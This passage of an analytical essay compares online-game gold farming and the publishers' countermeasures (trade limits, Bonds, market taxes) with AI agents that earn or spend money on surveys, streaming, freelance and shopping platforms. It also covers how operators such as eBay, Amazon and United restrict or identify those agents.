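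About a year after the change, Jagex's Andrew Gower told players that real-money trading was "MASSIVELY reduced" and that bots and card fraud were at some of the lowest levels he had seen. He gave no figures and admitted that some illegal trade remained. In Jagex's *Wilderness and Real-World Trading Q&A*, he said fines from credit card companies could otherwise have bankrupted the business. Players also got around the limit by adding junk items to a trade to make it look balanced, but Gower did not mind because he thought gold sellers could not use this method.

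Many players wanted free trade back. In December 2010 Jagex's chief executive, Mark Gerhard, put the question to a vote, warning in *Wilderness and Free Trade Vote* (2010) that cheating would become a bigger problem if free trade returned. Players cast more than 1.2 million votes within three weeks, over 91% of them for free trade, according to Jagex's *Wilderness and Free Trade to return on February 1st* (2011). Jagex restored free trade on 1 February 2011.

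The bots did become a serious problem. Gerhard, who posted as Mod MMG, later said that 200,000 suspicious accounts a day had been entering the game before a mass ban in 2011. According to his *Mod MMG on Myths and Misconceptions*, the ban removed 95% of them overnight, but bot makers were back to their old volumes within a year. Jagex also brought back part of the old limit. Under the rules in Gerhard's *Anti-Gold-Farming Measures*, a new free account could give away only 25,000 coins a day until its owner paid for membership, so a farm would need 40 days to move a million coins out of one such account.

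RuneScape is the best test of trade limits because Jagex both imposed and removed them. Illegal trade fell after the limits began, and bots were rampant in the year the limits ended. Jagex published no count of bots from the years in between, so the size of the effect is unknown. The burden on ordinary players is clearer, since more than a million votes went to restoring free trade even though Jagex had said cheating would increase.

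### Diablo III's auction houses

In Diablo III, players kill monsters to collect better equipment. In 2012 Blizzard opened two auction houses where players could sell that equipment to each other, one for game gold and one for real money. Blizzard hoped to replace the outside market that had grown up around Diablo II, the previous game.

*Diablo III Director Admits Auction House Mistakes* (Biessener, 2013) reports that Jay Wilson, the game's former director, said its auction houses reduced fraud and effectively ended trade with outside farming companies, but "really hurt the game". Blizzard had expected only a small share of players to use them, but almost everyone did. PC Gamer's *Diablo 3 auction house closing in March 2014* quotes game director Josh Mosqueira as saying they had "short-circuited our core reward loop". Players who could quickly buy a better sword had little reason to spend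 hours hunting for one. Blizzard closed both houses on 18 March 2014.

Wilson blamed the gold auctions more than the cash ones, according to The Daily Beast's *Diablo 3 Director Regrets Building an In-Game Market*. If he was right, making trade too easy did more damage than the use of cash. His claim about the outside market is the judgement of someone who had worked on the game, but he was admitting a failure and had little reason to make the system look good.

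### Worlds that allowed cash trade

Sony had avoided this problem by keeping its EverQuest II marketplace, Station Exchange, on separate servers. In its white paper, Sony described the marketplace as "a utility" rather than an extension of play, a passage Koster (2007) highlights in *SOE whitepaper on Station Exchange*. Diablo III's auction houses were also meant to be a utility, but they were open to everyone and became the easiest way to progress.

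Second Life allowed users to trade its currency for real money, so its currency sellers had no ban to evade. According to Koster's *Digging more into RMT*, once players can give each other things and send messages, they start to trade, and if goods are scarce and there are enough buyers, an outside market such as eBay follows. GOM, an outside exchange, put its own cash machines inside Second Life, so buyers no longer had to trust a stranger to deliver. Second Life had no levels to climb or monsters to beat, so bought wealth could not spoil a contest between players. A publisher of a competitive game would find it harder to allow such trade.

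In South Korea, exchanges such as ItemBay and ItemMania developed without the publishers' permission. They hold the buyer's payment until the goods arrive and charge a commission. Publishers could still ban people who used the exchanges, even after Korean courts acquitted two resellers.

Open exchanges do not seem to have made buying much more common. Korean players were only slightly more likely than Western ones to have bought currency, although those who did spent far more. The data come from different games and years, which explains some of that gap. The exchanges protect buyers from being cheated, but they also give farms an easy place to sell. The bot farms in Lineage Classic and AION 2 show that an open market did not remove the incentive to farm.

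### How a token works

Most publishers that sell currency now use a token, an item that gives its holder game time. CCP introduced PLEX in EVE Online, Jagex introduced Bonds in RuneScape in September 2013, and Blizzard followed with the WoW Token in 2015.

A Bond cost $5 at launch and could be redeemed for 14 days of membership. Suppose Anna has money and wants gold, while Ben has gold and doesn't want to pay cash for membership. Anna buys a Bond from Jagex and sells it to Ben inside the game at a price they agree on, and Ben redeems it. Jagex has $5, and Anna has gold that Ben earned by playing. The sale creates no gold, unlike a bot that kills monsters for coins. If Ben wanted to resell the Bond instead, he would have to pay a tax of 10% of its value. That tax removed over 13 billion coins from the game in the first week.

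A token also limits what illegal sellers can charge, since nobody has a reason to pay them more than the official price. In practice they must charge less, because their customers risk losing the gold or the account. The most a careful buyer would pay is

highest illegal price = (1 − q) × P − B

where P is the official price of the same amount of gold, q is the chance of losing the gold to a scam or confiscation, and B is the expected cost of a ban.

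Suppose a token costs $20 and sells for 200,000 gold. A buyer sees a 10% chance of losing the gold and a 5% chance of a ban from an account worth $100 to them, so B is $5. The buyer would pay an illegal seller at most 0.9 × $20 − $5 = $13 for 200,000 gold. The last column of the table uses stricter enforcement, with a 30% chance of losing the gold and a 15% chance of a ban.

| Gold that one $20 token fetches | Official price of 200,000 gold | Highest illegal price | Highest illegal price, strict enforcement |
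|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | $16 | $9.40 | No sale |
| 200,000 | $20 | $13 | No sale |
| 100,000 | $40 | $31 | $13 |

The cap changes with the market. If many players want gold and few want to buy game time with it, each token fetches less gold, so the official price of gold rises and illegal sellers can charge more. In the bottom row, even strict enforcement leaves them a price that a farm might accept. Punishing buyers and selling tokens therefore work better together.

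### What Bonds did to illegal trade

Unlike most publishers, Jagex published figures after one week. Mod Pips reported in *Bonds* that the wealth gold farmers put into the game had fallen by 81%, the number of illegal trades by 61% and the amount of wealth traded by 63%. Illegal sales may have fallen less than farming because sellers still had stock.

That week Jagex also deployed an upgraded tool for analysing trades and permanently banned tens of thousands of accounts that used unauthorised programs. Its figures could include only the illegal trades it identified, and sellers had good reason to disguise their trades better. A month later, in a press release reprinted in Ten Ton Hammer's *RuneScape Claims Gold Farming Nearly Eradicated* (2013), Jagex announced "near total eradication" of gold farming, with a headline claiming that illegal transactions had fallen by 80%. In the first-week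 figures, the 81% drop was in farmed wealth, and transactions had fallen by less.

Gerhard later reported that suspicious activity in the main game had stayed at record lows since Bonds were introduced, helped by better bot detection. But some of the farming may have moved to Old School RuneScape, a separate version of the game that Jagex had not yet covered as thoroughly. He also said that a change to the combat system had driven some players away from the main game, which would have reduced demand for gold.

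In *Permanent F2P Discussion* (2015), Jagex said that 25% of Old School players had already used Bonds indirectly, through clans that swapped gold between the two games. It asked players to vote on adding Bonds to Old School together with a permanent free version. It expected less illegal trade, but admitted that Bonds "won't solve the bot problem on their own" and that free play would bring in more bots. Its main argument was commercial, as it forecast more members in five years' time because some people who would otherwise stop paying for membership could buy it with gold.

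Engadget reported that, by the time of a later press release, Jagex had sold about 2.3 million bonds, which comes to about $11.5 million at the launch price. Players had redeemed more than 80% of them for membership. But the illegal trade continued in Old School RuneScape, where Jagex banned 237,923 bots in October 2017 alone, according to its *Protecting Game Integrity* (2017). PC Gamer's *Old School RuneScape says no more Mr Nice Guy* reports that Jagex later announced harsher penalties for gold buyers, whom it had treated more leniently than sellers.

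EVE Online is not a cleaner test, because CCP was already selling PLEX when it carried out its 2009 bans. Hijackers later supplied most of the game's illegal currency. They did not have to pay to produce it, so a lower price would hurt them less than it would hurt farmers.

### What a 1% tax did in Old School RuneScape

*Market Interventions in a Large-Scale Virtual Economy* (Hogan-Hennessy, Xenopoulos and Silva, 2022) provides the most careful measurements. On 9 December 2021 Jagex began to take 1% of each sale on the Grand Exchange, the game's central market, and used the proceeds to buy certain expensive items from players and delete them. It bought 34 kinds of item at first and added 27 more a week later. The researchers had a year of daily prices and trading volumes for about 4,000 items, collected through a program that roughly three quarters of players used.

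They used the tax's thresholds to isolate its effect. Items that sold for less than 100 coins were untaxed, so an item at 99 coins should trade much like one at 101 apart from the tax. They detected no difference in volume between items on either side. The tax was also capped at 5 million coins, the amount due on an item worth 500 million. From how the relationship between price and trading volume changed at that point, they estimated that the tax cut trading in the most expensive items by 6.9%, with a plausible range of 1% to 13%.

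The study compared the items that Jagex bought and deleted with other expensive items whose prices had not moved together with theirs. Prices in the two groups had followed similar paths before the change. Afterwards, prices rose about 7% more for the first batch of deleted items than for the comparison group, and about 14% more for the second batch. Jagex's purchases had raised demand, while the number of items that players traded did not measurably change.

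They also tracked seven illegal gold sellers, whose average price stayed at about 49.5 cents per million coins throughout. Hogan-Hennessy and colleagues concluded that the interventions had not meaningfully affected illegal trade, but this was a weak test. A seller who passed on the full 1% tax would have raised the price by half a cent, while prices across sellers and dates ranged from about 40 to 60 cents. The study also had no data on how much gold the sellers sold, so it is little evidence of what a heavier tax or a new token would do.

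The price gap between illegal and official gold is more informative. Hogan-Hennessy and colleagues use Bonds to calculate an official price of about $1.45 per million coins, but elsewhere they give an average of $4.17. The second figure may be the number of coins, in millions, that a $6.99 Bond sold for, which would make the official price $1.68 per million. At either $1.45 or $1.68, illegal gold cost roughly a third as much as official gold or less, compared with a little under half in 2018.

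### Why illegal sales survived

Illegal sellers charged a third of the official price, so the cap can't have set their prices. Competition between them probably did, since their prices were close together. A token drives out farms only if it pushes the highest price buyers will pay below a farm's cost of producing gold. That cost can be very low where wages are low or bots do the work. During Venezuela's economic crisis, people farmed RuneScape gold for a few dollars a day, which was often more than a salaried job paid.

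Mod Pips argued that Bonds did not need to match the illegal price, because players set the price of a Bond themselves and it would settle at a level they accepted. That explains why Bonds find buyers, but not why someone who cares little about the risk of a ban would pay three times the illegal price. Tokens mainly attract cautious buyers and people who want to follow the rules, while the illegal sellers keep the other customers.

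The design also limits how much gold the official channel can supply, because all of it comes from players who would rather spend gold than cash on game time. A publisher could undercut every farmer by creating gold and selling it at 40 cents per million, but that would cause the inflation it blames on farmers. Blizzard and Jagex left the supply to players, which protects the game's economy but makes official gold more expensive when demand rises.

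Tokens also do not help people who want to turn gold into money. As the Court of Appeal noted in the Lakeman case, players cannot cash in their wealth with Jagex. A player who quits with a large fortune, or a farmer who lives on the proceeds, still has to sell illegally. Gold sellers also offer services that players cannot get with tokens, such as power-levelling and ready-made accounts.

Bonds can even make farming cheaper. At the 2022 prices, a $6.99 Bond cost about 4.8 million coins in the game, which a farm could have sold for only about $2.40 on the illegal market. By buying Bonds with gold, a farm could pay for an account's membership at roughly a third of the cash price, with less need for a stolen credit card. This reduces card fraud, one of the worst harms that publishers blamed on farming, but also helps the farms that remain.

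### Outside traders who rigged the market

By September 2026, cryptocurrency traders had begun hoarding Robin Hood hats, a fairly rare item in Jagex's Old School RuneScape, to promote a meme coin linked to the game's items. The scheme did not require selling gold. According to GamesRadar+'s *Crypto traders rigged the market of classic MMO Old School RuneScape*, the traders seem to have wanted enough publicity to attract buyers to the coin and collect fees on their trades.

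Jagex announced a "zero-tolerance approach" and classed the practice as real-money trading, because people were moving prices in the game for financial gain outside it. That stretches the usual meaning of the term, since the traders could profit without selling hats or game gold. Neither of Jagex's earlier remedies would have stopped them. A limit on unequal trades still allows people to buy hats at fair prices, and a token does not compete with a bet on the price of a hat.

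Jagex can ban the accounts that hoard items, but it has no control over the coin. It kept sole discretion over what counts as malicious manipulation. It also warned that it may act against players whose trades have unintended consequences for the economy, and that the severity would depend on what it suspects they intended. Many honest players also buy up scarce items hoping to resell them at a profit, and their trades could look the same in the game's records.

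## Which AI agents resemble gold farmers?

The traders who hoarded Robin Hood hats caused trouble for Jagex without selling any gold, and many AI agents also break an operator's rules without farming anything. An operator may forbid both an agent that fills in surveys for pay and one that buys its user a pair of shoes, but only the survey agent takes money out. Five questions help to sort such cases: whether the agent earns or spends, who issues the value, whether that value is real money, whom the agent acts for, and whether its activity burdens other users.

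| | Earns or spends | Who issues the value | Real money? | Acts for | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold farmer | Earns | The publisher, as game gold | Only after a forbidden sale | The farm | Crowding, spam, sometimes inflation |
| Survey agent | Earns | Researchers, through the platform | Yes | Account holder | Useless data, fewer places for people |
| AI music played by bots | Earns | The streaming service | Yes | Uploader | Lower royalties for musicians |
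| AI-run freelance account | Earns | Clients, through the marketplace | Yes | Account holder | More competition, misled clients |
| Trading program | Earns, but can lose its stake | Other traders | Yes | Account holder | Slower traders lose money |
| Shopping agent | Spends | Its user | Yes | Its user | Usually little |

Gold became money only when another player paid for it outside the game. In the AI cases that earn money, the platform pays in dollars, so the agents' owners need no resellers or buyers. The platform therefore can't reduce demand by punishing buyers or selling its own token. But the money usually passes through the platform before it reaches the agent's owner, and the platform can withhold it, whereas a game publisher can delete only the gold that a farm hasn't sold yet.

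### Surveys and small paid tasks

Academics and companies pay people small sums to answer questionnaires or label pictures on sites such as Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Both sites prohibit AI and automated tools, according to WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide*. The guide separates agents that pose as respondents from human respondents who get help from a chatbot. The agents are closer to gold-farming bots, since one owner could run many at once.

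So far, few AI agents seem to be answering online surveys. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a preregistered study, recruited 5,200 respondents from 10 platforms and used an automated check that had separated agents from people without error in a pilot. Phelim Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, reports that agents made up 1% or less of respondents on every type of platform except MTurk. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* appears to describe the same study. It reports that under 1% of about 4,800 responses were suspect, compared with about 16% of 400 from one other company, presumably MTurk. That is about 64 suspect responses from one source and fewer than 48 from all the others combined.

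Prolific, which competes with MTurk, paid for the study and built the detector. But false alarms alone probably don't explain the gap, because a detector that wrongly flagged many people would have flagged them on the other platforms too. Missed agents are a bigger worry because, as with NCSoft's ban list, any agent the detector failed to recognise counts as a person.

Prolific has also compared several ways of telling agents from people, including visual illusions that AI models misread and records of every mouse movement. The company says its own check never flagged a person as an agent in testing, but the people tested were 125 of its best-rated participants. Someone with an unusual browser or a screen reader may be more likely to trigger a false alarm, so the false alarm rate could be higher among ordinary participants.

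People who answer online studies carelessly or dishonestly may still do more damage to the data than agents do. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman says the MTurk accounts behind poor data were probably human, but Litman's studies ran from 2018 to 2023, before capable AI agents were widely available.

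Research Live's *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, a trade opinion piece, lists the penalties for an agent caught on a survey platform as permanent exclusion, lost earnings and blacklisting on other platforms. It argues that survey fraud pays only at scale, and that platforms prevent fraud at that scale by allowing one account per person and limiting how many surveys each person gets.

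Withholding pay can make a farm account unprofitable. Suppose an agent earns $8 a day from surveys and costs $1 a day to run. Its account costs $40 and earns nothing for the first three days, and the platform bans it after 30 days. If the owner loses only the last day's pay, the account makes a profit of $138. If the platform holds pay for two weeks and keeps whatever is unpaid at the ban, the profit falls to $34. With a three-week hold, the owner loses $22. Honest respondents would have to wait just as long for their pay, and anyone wrongly flagged would lose the withheld money unless they won a claim under the contract.

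Researchers who pay for answers from people get nothing useful from an agent, so platforms that recruit research participants have a strong reason to act against agents. Game publishers had less reason to act against gold farmers, who paid subscriptions like other players. Prolific credits researchers with twice what they spent on participants it flags as inauthentic, so each flag costs the company money, which should discourage careless flagging.

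Prolific also asks participants for a new live video selfie from time to time, without warning, and compares it with their identity document. It suspends anyone who fails, and anyone who misses the one-hour deadline has to repeat all 50 checks for new participants. This should work against people who buy or steal accounts, as farms did in Lineage Classic to replace banned ones. It works less well against a genuine account holder, who can pass the selfie check and then let the agent continue the survey. That person still has only one account, so a farm would have to recruit many such people.

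### Music that bots play

Streaming fraud is the closest match to gold farming. According to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, streaming services pay royalties from a limited pool of revenue, so every fraudulent payment leaves less for real musicians. Suppose a service divides $300,000 among 100 million plays, or 0.3 cents each. If bots made 8 million of those plays, their owners collect $24,000. If the service removes the fake plays, the other 92 million earn about 0.33 cents each. Fake plays reduce what each real play earns, much as extra farmed gold can reduce what each coin buys.

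The best-documented case is that of Michael Smith, a North Carolina musician who claimed hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs as his own and had programs stream them billions of times between 2017 and 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Fake AI songs streamed billions of times, netting fraudster $10 million*. *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M* (Compton, 2026) reports that he used up to 10,000 bot accounts at a time. AI provided enough songs to spread the streams thinly. Two billion streams of a single song would be an obvious fraud, but across 200,000 songs over seven years they come to about four a day per song.

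Like a gold farm, Smith needed cheap accounts. His royalties came to $8,091,843.64. If he had run all 10,000 accounts for the whole seven years, each would have earned a little under $10 a month, about the price of one subscription. To profit, he must have run fewer accounts for much of the time or paid less for them.

A music distributor flagged Michael Smith's streams as abuse in March 2018 and threatened that October to pull his releases, according to Novaknown's *Flagged as Abuse in 2018, Michael Smith's AI-song Bots Kept Getting Paid* (2026). Smith called the warning "absolutely wrong and crazy" and kept receiving royalties. The way streaming services pay royalties may have contributed. If the royalty pool is a fixed share of revenue, a service pays out the same total whether or not it catches the fraud, and bots on paid accounts add to its income.

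Smith pleaded guilty in March 2026 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud and agreed to forfeit the full amount. On 6 October a federal judge in New York sentenced him to 18 months in prison. The U.S. Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026) calls this its first criminal case of "Super-Intelligence Assisted" streaming fraud, though the scheme began in 2017. Prosecutors had wanted close to four years, according to Cooke's *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (2026). Music Business Worldwide reports that in March 2024 a Danish court also sentenced a man to 18 months after he used bots to inflate plays of 689 tracks.

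Deezer, a French streaming service, received about 20,000 AI-generated tracks a day in April 2025, or 18% of uploads. By June 2026 it was receiving about 90,000 a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. Yet these tracks drew only 1–3% of plays, and up to 85% of those plays were fraudulent in 2025, compared with 8% across the whole catalogue, according to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026).

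AI-generated songs are useful to fraudsters, but streaming fraud does not depend on them. At the 85% rate, fake plays of AI tracks would make up roughly 0.9–2.6% of all plays on Deezer. Fraud of every kind made up 8%, so at least two thirds of the fake plays went to other music.

Deezer's detection tool recognises AI tracks by inaudible traces that each music generator leaves in the sound. Deezer says the tool misses about 2 in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. At those rates, if 90,000 AI tracks and 90,000 human ones were uploaded in a day, it would miss about 180 AI tracks and wrongly flag fewer than nine human ones. Game publishers have a harder job, because bots are usually a small minority of their accounts. Deezer licenses the tool to other companies, so it has an interest in showing that AI music is a large problem and that the tool works.

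A flag shows only that software made the track, which Deezer allows. Deezer does not allow faked plays, and it excludes them from the royalty calculation whether or not the music is AI-made. It also keeps all detected AI tracks out of its recommendations, more than 42 million of them by August 2026, according to Deezer's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026). In July it announced that it would take down AI tracks used for fraud and those that nobody had played for six months. It plans to let listeners hide AI music altogether by the end of the year.

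If a service detects fake plays before it pays royalties, the fraudster earns nothing and still has to pay for the accounts. Smith profited because the services paid him before they detected his fake plays.

### Freelance work and trading

Someone who runs AI agents through several freelance accounts also earns real money from strangers. How closely this resembles gold farming depends on what the client wants. A client who needs a logo may not care who drew it, just as many gold buyers didn't care whether a person or a bot had earned the gold, but a client who thinks they have hired a particular person has been misled. Other freelancers have the same complaint as the manual farmers in World of Warcraft Classic, who said that bots never rest and push down prices.

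Reliable counts of such accounts are hard to find, and the accounts are probably hard to detect. A game's server logs record every move a character makes, but a freelance marketplace may see little more than some messages and a finished file. Many marketplaces hold the client's payment until the client approves the work, much as South Korea's item exchanges hold a buyer's money until delivery. A marketplace that discovers an undisclosed agent could therefore return the money, although a client who is happy with the work may not ask for a refund.

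Automated trading on prediction markets is a weaker match. These markets sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 40 cents implies a probability of about 40%. If news raises the chance to 70% and a program buys 500 contracts at 40 cents before the sellers can withdraw their offers, the program gains $150 on average and the sellers lose the same amount.

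That burdens other users, but the program risks its owner's money and helps the price catch up with the news. Kalshi and Polymarket, two of the largest prediction markets, provide official interfaces for trading programs. An automated trader that follows their rules has the operator's permission, so the operator has nothing to detect and no reason to withhold the winnings. A program that trades with itself to fake activity is cheating, but so is a person who does the same by hand.

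### Agents that shop

Shopping agents are the least like gold farmers, because the user asks for the purchase and pays with their own money, and the shop makes a sale. Meta's AI agent Muse, released in September 2026, can book travel, send emails and buy things. It pays through Stripe's Link service, according to The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*. Within two months, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse agents, mostly to shop. Over a quarter of users spend more than $200 on an average purchase, as Yildirim (2026) reports from Meta's earnings call in *Online Shopping Platforms Turn Against Third-Party AI Agents*.

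In games, the closest equivalent to Meta's Muse agent is a power-leveller, who also has the user's permission but not the operator's. *Amazon Brings Down the Hammer on Meta's Muse AI Agent* (Gil, 2026) reports that Amazon has asked Meta to keep Muse off Amazon's site for this reason. But power-levellers sold progress that players were supposed to earn themselves, whereas a shop is willing to sell its goods to anyone who can pay.

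A shopping agent can still inconvenience other people. The RealReal, a second-hand luxury website, reserves an item for 20 minutes when a shopper adds it to the cart. In October 2026 Mia Sato, a reporter for The Verge, had Muse add ten new listings from a favourite brand to a cart, then add them again each time the reservation ran out. Nobody else could buy the items for hours, and Sato never intended to buy them, according to EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Repeatedly Put The RealReal Listings Back in a Cart* (2026).

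Keeping ten items reserved for six hours takes 18 rounds of reservations. A person could do it by hand, but few would bother. Apetrei (2026) points out in *eBay restricts third-party AI agents, including Meta's Muse* that shops largely designed their sites around the limits of human shoppers. The harm resembles the crowding that gold farmers caused in games.

Sato was testing the site and made no profit, but a reseller could use the same trick to make money. The reseller could reserve a $400 handbag, advertise it elsewhere for $500 and buy it only after finding a customer. That would risk little of the reseller's own money, and other shoppers would either pay more or miss out. The reseller would be using the same software as an ordinary shopper, but to profit at other users' expense.

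The RealReal responded by making it harder for agents to log in, fill carts and check out, which also shuts out agents whose users want to buy something. A limit on how often one account can reserve the same item would be narrower and apply equally to people. NCSoft's daily cap on gathering in AION 2 worked on the same principle.

Meta's plans could also make it harder to separate agents that spend money from agents that earn it. PYMNTS's *Meta’s Muse Can’t Order a Pizza Without Help* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, expects Muse to help people earn money as well as save it, with Meta taking a small cut of each transaction. Muse needed so much supervision on the three ordinary errands the article tried that the article compared it to an intern. If Muse can help people earn money, though, it could do paid tasks on platforms that forbid agents.

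### Could agents have an economy of their own?

One way to limit such trouble would be to have agents trade mainly with each other, in markets built for them. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) examines how separate such markets could be from the human economy. It defines "permeability" as the degree to which events on one side affect the other, and predicts that the agent economy will be highly permeable unless it is deliberately designed not to be. In practice, that means agents taking part in ordinary markets, as the survey and shopping agents already do.

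They say a fully sealed market would be useless because agents have to buy things from people and businesses. They suggest that a separate currency for agents could partly insulate the ordinary economy. If thousands of fast-trading agents caused a crash like the 2010 stock market crash, which automated trading is thought to have caused, less of the damage would spread. People could perhaps exchange the agent currency for ordinary money, but under rules and with some human oversight.

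Game publishers had separate currencies but could not stop players from selling them for cash. An agent currency would have the same weakness if agents could transfer it to each other. To close that gap in RuneScape, Jagex had to restrict gifts, loans and fights as well as sales, and it controlled the whole game. Tomašev and colleagues note that no single actor controls an agent economy's permeability, meaning how easily value moves in and out of it, so a market spread over many companies would be even harder to close.

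Farmers could also exploit some of the proposed uses of the currency. In one example, two users' agents want the same holiday accommodation, and one gives way in return for payment in agent currency. An agent whose user didn't want to travel could ask for the room just to be paid for giving it up. This would resemble the cart trick from The RealReal, with the addition of a payment.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving every user the same amount of agent currency, so that people with weaker agents can bid for shared resources, such as computing power, on equal terms. Suppose 1,000 users get 100 credits each, and a farm opens 500 fake accounts. The farm then holds 50,000 of the 150,000 credits, or a third, and can sell them to anyone who wants to outbid other users. They also see a need for credentials and agent registration, which would make fake accounts harder to open. But a real user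 with no interest in the auctions could still sell their 100 credits for cash.

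## How are platform operators responding to AI agents?

Online shops began writing rules for AI agents in 2025 and made them much stricter in 2026. In November 2026, United became the first US airline to ban agents from booking. The responses fall into five types, and most large operators use several at once, much as game publishers banned gold farmers while selling tokens.

| Response | What the operator does | Examples |
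|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Bars agents in its terms | eBay (February 2026), United Airlines (November 2026), Depop (from January 2027) |
| Blocking | Uses software to keep agents out | Amazon against Meta's Muse; eBay and Target in some cases |
| Licensing | Admits chosen partners on its own terms | eBay with OpenAI's Operator; Amazon with Anthropic's Claude, for sellers only |
| Own agent | Offers an agent that it controls | Amazon's Buy For Me; an eBay pilot; Meta AI in WhatsApp |
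| Open access | Lets outside agents search and buy | Shopify |

### What the terms now forbid

eBay posted a new user agreement on 20 January 2026, and it took effect for existing users a month later. Morton (2026), in *eBay Explicitly Bans AI "Buy For Me" Agents*, compares the old and new wording. The old version already barred robots, scrapers and "other automated means" from using eBay without its permission. The new one adds examples: "buy-for-me agents", bots driven by large language models (the AI models behind chatbots), and "any end-to-end flow that attempts to place orders without human review". eBay had therefore banned shopping agents before they were common, and the new wording mainly made the ban harder to dispute.

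On the plain wording of eBay's terms, an agent that finds a camera, fills in the order and waits for its user to approve it needs eBay's permission, because it is an automated means of using the site. The phrase about human review describes only one example in an expressly incomplete list, so it does not exempt the agent.

Depop, a second-hand fashion marketplace that eBay bought from Etsy in 2026 for $1.4 billion, will adopt almost the same wording on 1 January 2027. *Depop Adds AI Agent Restrictions, Arbitration & Class Action Waiver* (Morton, 2026) notes that the new wording applies only to users in the United States. Depop's terms for other countries keep an older ban on bots and scraping. Depop still allows cross-listing tools, which post a seller's item on several marketplaces. These tools are also automated, but they bring Depop more goods to sell, while a shopping agent comes between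 Depop and the buyer. The new US terms also give Depop more power to hold sellers' money.

United's ban is stricter. On 11 November 2026 the airline revised its contract of carriage, which passengers accept by buying a ticket. The new Rule 6.J.6 prohibits "the use of AI Agents to make, modify or service a Ticket" or to buy anything else from United. The definition of an AI agent applies "whether or not Passenger or another individual supervises or approves its actions". Rijo (2026), in *United bans AI agents from buying its tickets, seats and upgrades*, reports that an agent may still look up flights and show prices, but the customer has to complete the purchase.

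United put agents on its list of prohibited practices, alongside ways of dodging its fares such as booking a cheaper trip through a city and getting off there. A traveller whose agent pays the full fare has not dodged anything, but United says it will cancel agents' bookings without notice. Rijo points out that the penalties clause covers any breach of the rules, although its examples do not mention agents. The penalties include refusing boarding, deleting miles and banning the passenger for life.

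Penalties like these should deter travellers more than bans deterred gold farms. A farm can replace a banned account for a few dollars, but a frequent flyer could lose years of miles or be turned away at the gate. The traveller bears this risk, not the company that built the agent.

### How operators keep agents out

The oldest technical tool is robots.txt, a website's public file listing the pages that all automated visitors, or particular named ones, should avoid. Modern Retail's *EBay adds new AI agent policy to its website* (2025) found in December 2025 that eBay had added a "Robot & Agent Policy" to its file, several weeks before it changed the user agreement. eBay also named companies including Perplexity and Anthropic in the file, according to EcommerceBytes' *eBay Bans AI Shopping Agents, Updates Arbitration Provision*.

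The operator writes robots.txt, but the company behind the visiting program decides whether to obey it. This works reasonably well for search engines, which visit under a known name and usually want good relations with websites, but badly for an agent that uses no name of its own. *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (Manic, 2026) explains that Amazon relied on its Conditions of Use against Muse because there was no user agent (the name a program gives when it requests a page) to list in robots.txt.

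Amazon had blocked Meta's AI assistant, Muse, by 21 September 2026, after Meta refused a request to keep it off Amazon's site, according to *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026). People who try to shop there with Muse now get a message that the agent is not authorised. Amazon is also working to block agents from Google and OpenAI, according to *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (TechSpot, 2026).

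To block an agent that doesn't identify itself, an operator has to recognise it by how it behaves or where it connects from. Muse runs on Meta's cloud computers, so its visits should come from a data centre rather than a shopper's home. An agent inside the shopper's own browser is harder to spot because it uses the shopper's connection and login.

Operators can also mistake a user's agent for a hacker. In early October 2026, software engineer Alex Wennerberg was trying out an AI assistant called Instinct when more than 20 new listings rapidly appeared on his eBay account. eBay suspected a break-in, so it removed the listings, reset his password and locked the account, according to Gazetteer SF's *Thanks to AI assistants, the internet is starting to look like* (2026). The suspicion was reasonable because a hacker with a stolen password might also post many listings quickly. eBay could see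 that software was probably using the account, but not that Wennerberg had allowed it.

In November eBay began to block some agents from browsing as well. One Muse user received a daily digest of watches for sale on eBay for several weeks, until the agent reported that the site had blocked it. Apetrei reports that in some later tests Muse sent people to other sites that copied eBay's listings. When eBay banned sales of EverQuest goods years earlier, the trade similarly moved to sellers such as IGE. A shopper who follows a copied listing can still buy from eBay, but eBay has less control over what the shopper sees first.

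eBay's spokesperson, Sybille St. Arromand, said the restrictions were not a blanket ban. eBay allows AI search and some navigation with an agent's help, and blocks unauthorised scraping, including the collection of data to train models. It did not explain why Muse had lost access. Because the user agreement forbids nearly all automation without permission, eBay can tolerate an agent one week and block it the next without changing a word.

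### How an agent can prove who it is

Operators would not have to guess if agents identified themselves reliably. A user agent name is poor proof of identity because any program can use any name. Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard in development at the Internet Engineering Task Force, uses digital signatures instead.

The agent's maker creates a pair of linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other on its website. The agent signs each request with the private key, and the shop checks the signature with the published key. A stranger who copies the agent's name can't produce a valid signature. Cloudflare, a company that many websites use to filter their traffic, has promoted the system and can check signatures for its customers.

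A valid signature shows which company's agent is visiting, but not whether the account holder approved the purchase or whether the agent will behave well. Other systems deal with payment. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, a user signs a record of what the agent may buy, such as running shoes for up to $120. If the agent orders a $300 pair, the record helps the shop, the bank and the user work out who made the mistake. OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol lets an agent place an order through the shop's checkout system, using a payment credential limited to that shop and a maximum amount. The shop can decline the order. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol uses signed messages to help shops tell approved agents from other bots.

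| Tool | Who writes the rules | Who decides whether an agent gets in |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | The operator | The agent's maker, by obeying or ignoring it |
| Bot blocking | The operator, or a contractor such as Cloudflare | The operator, if it recognises the agent |
| Signed identity | Internet engineers, through a shared standard | The operator, once it knows who is visiting |
| Payment protocols | Visa, Google, or OpenAI and Stripe | The shop, by joining and accepting orders |

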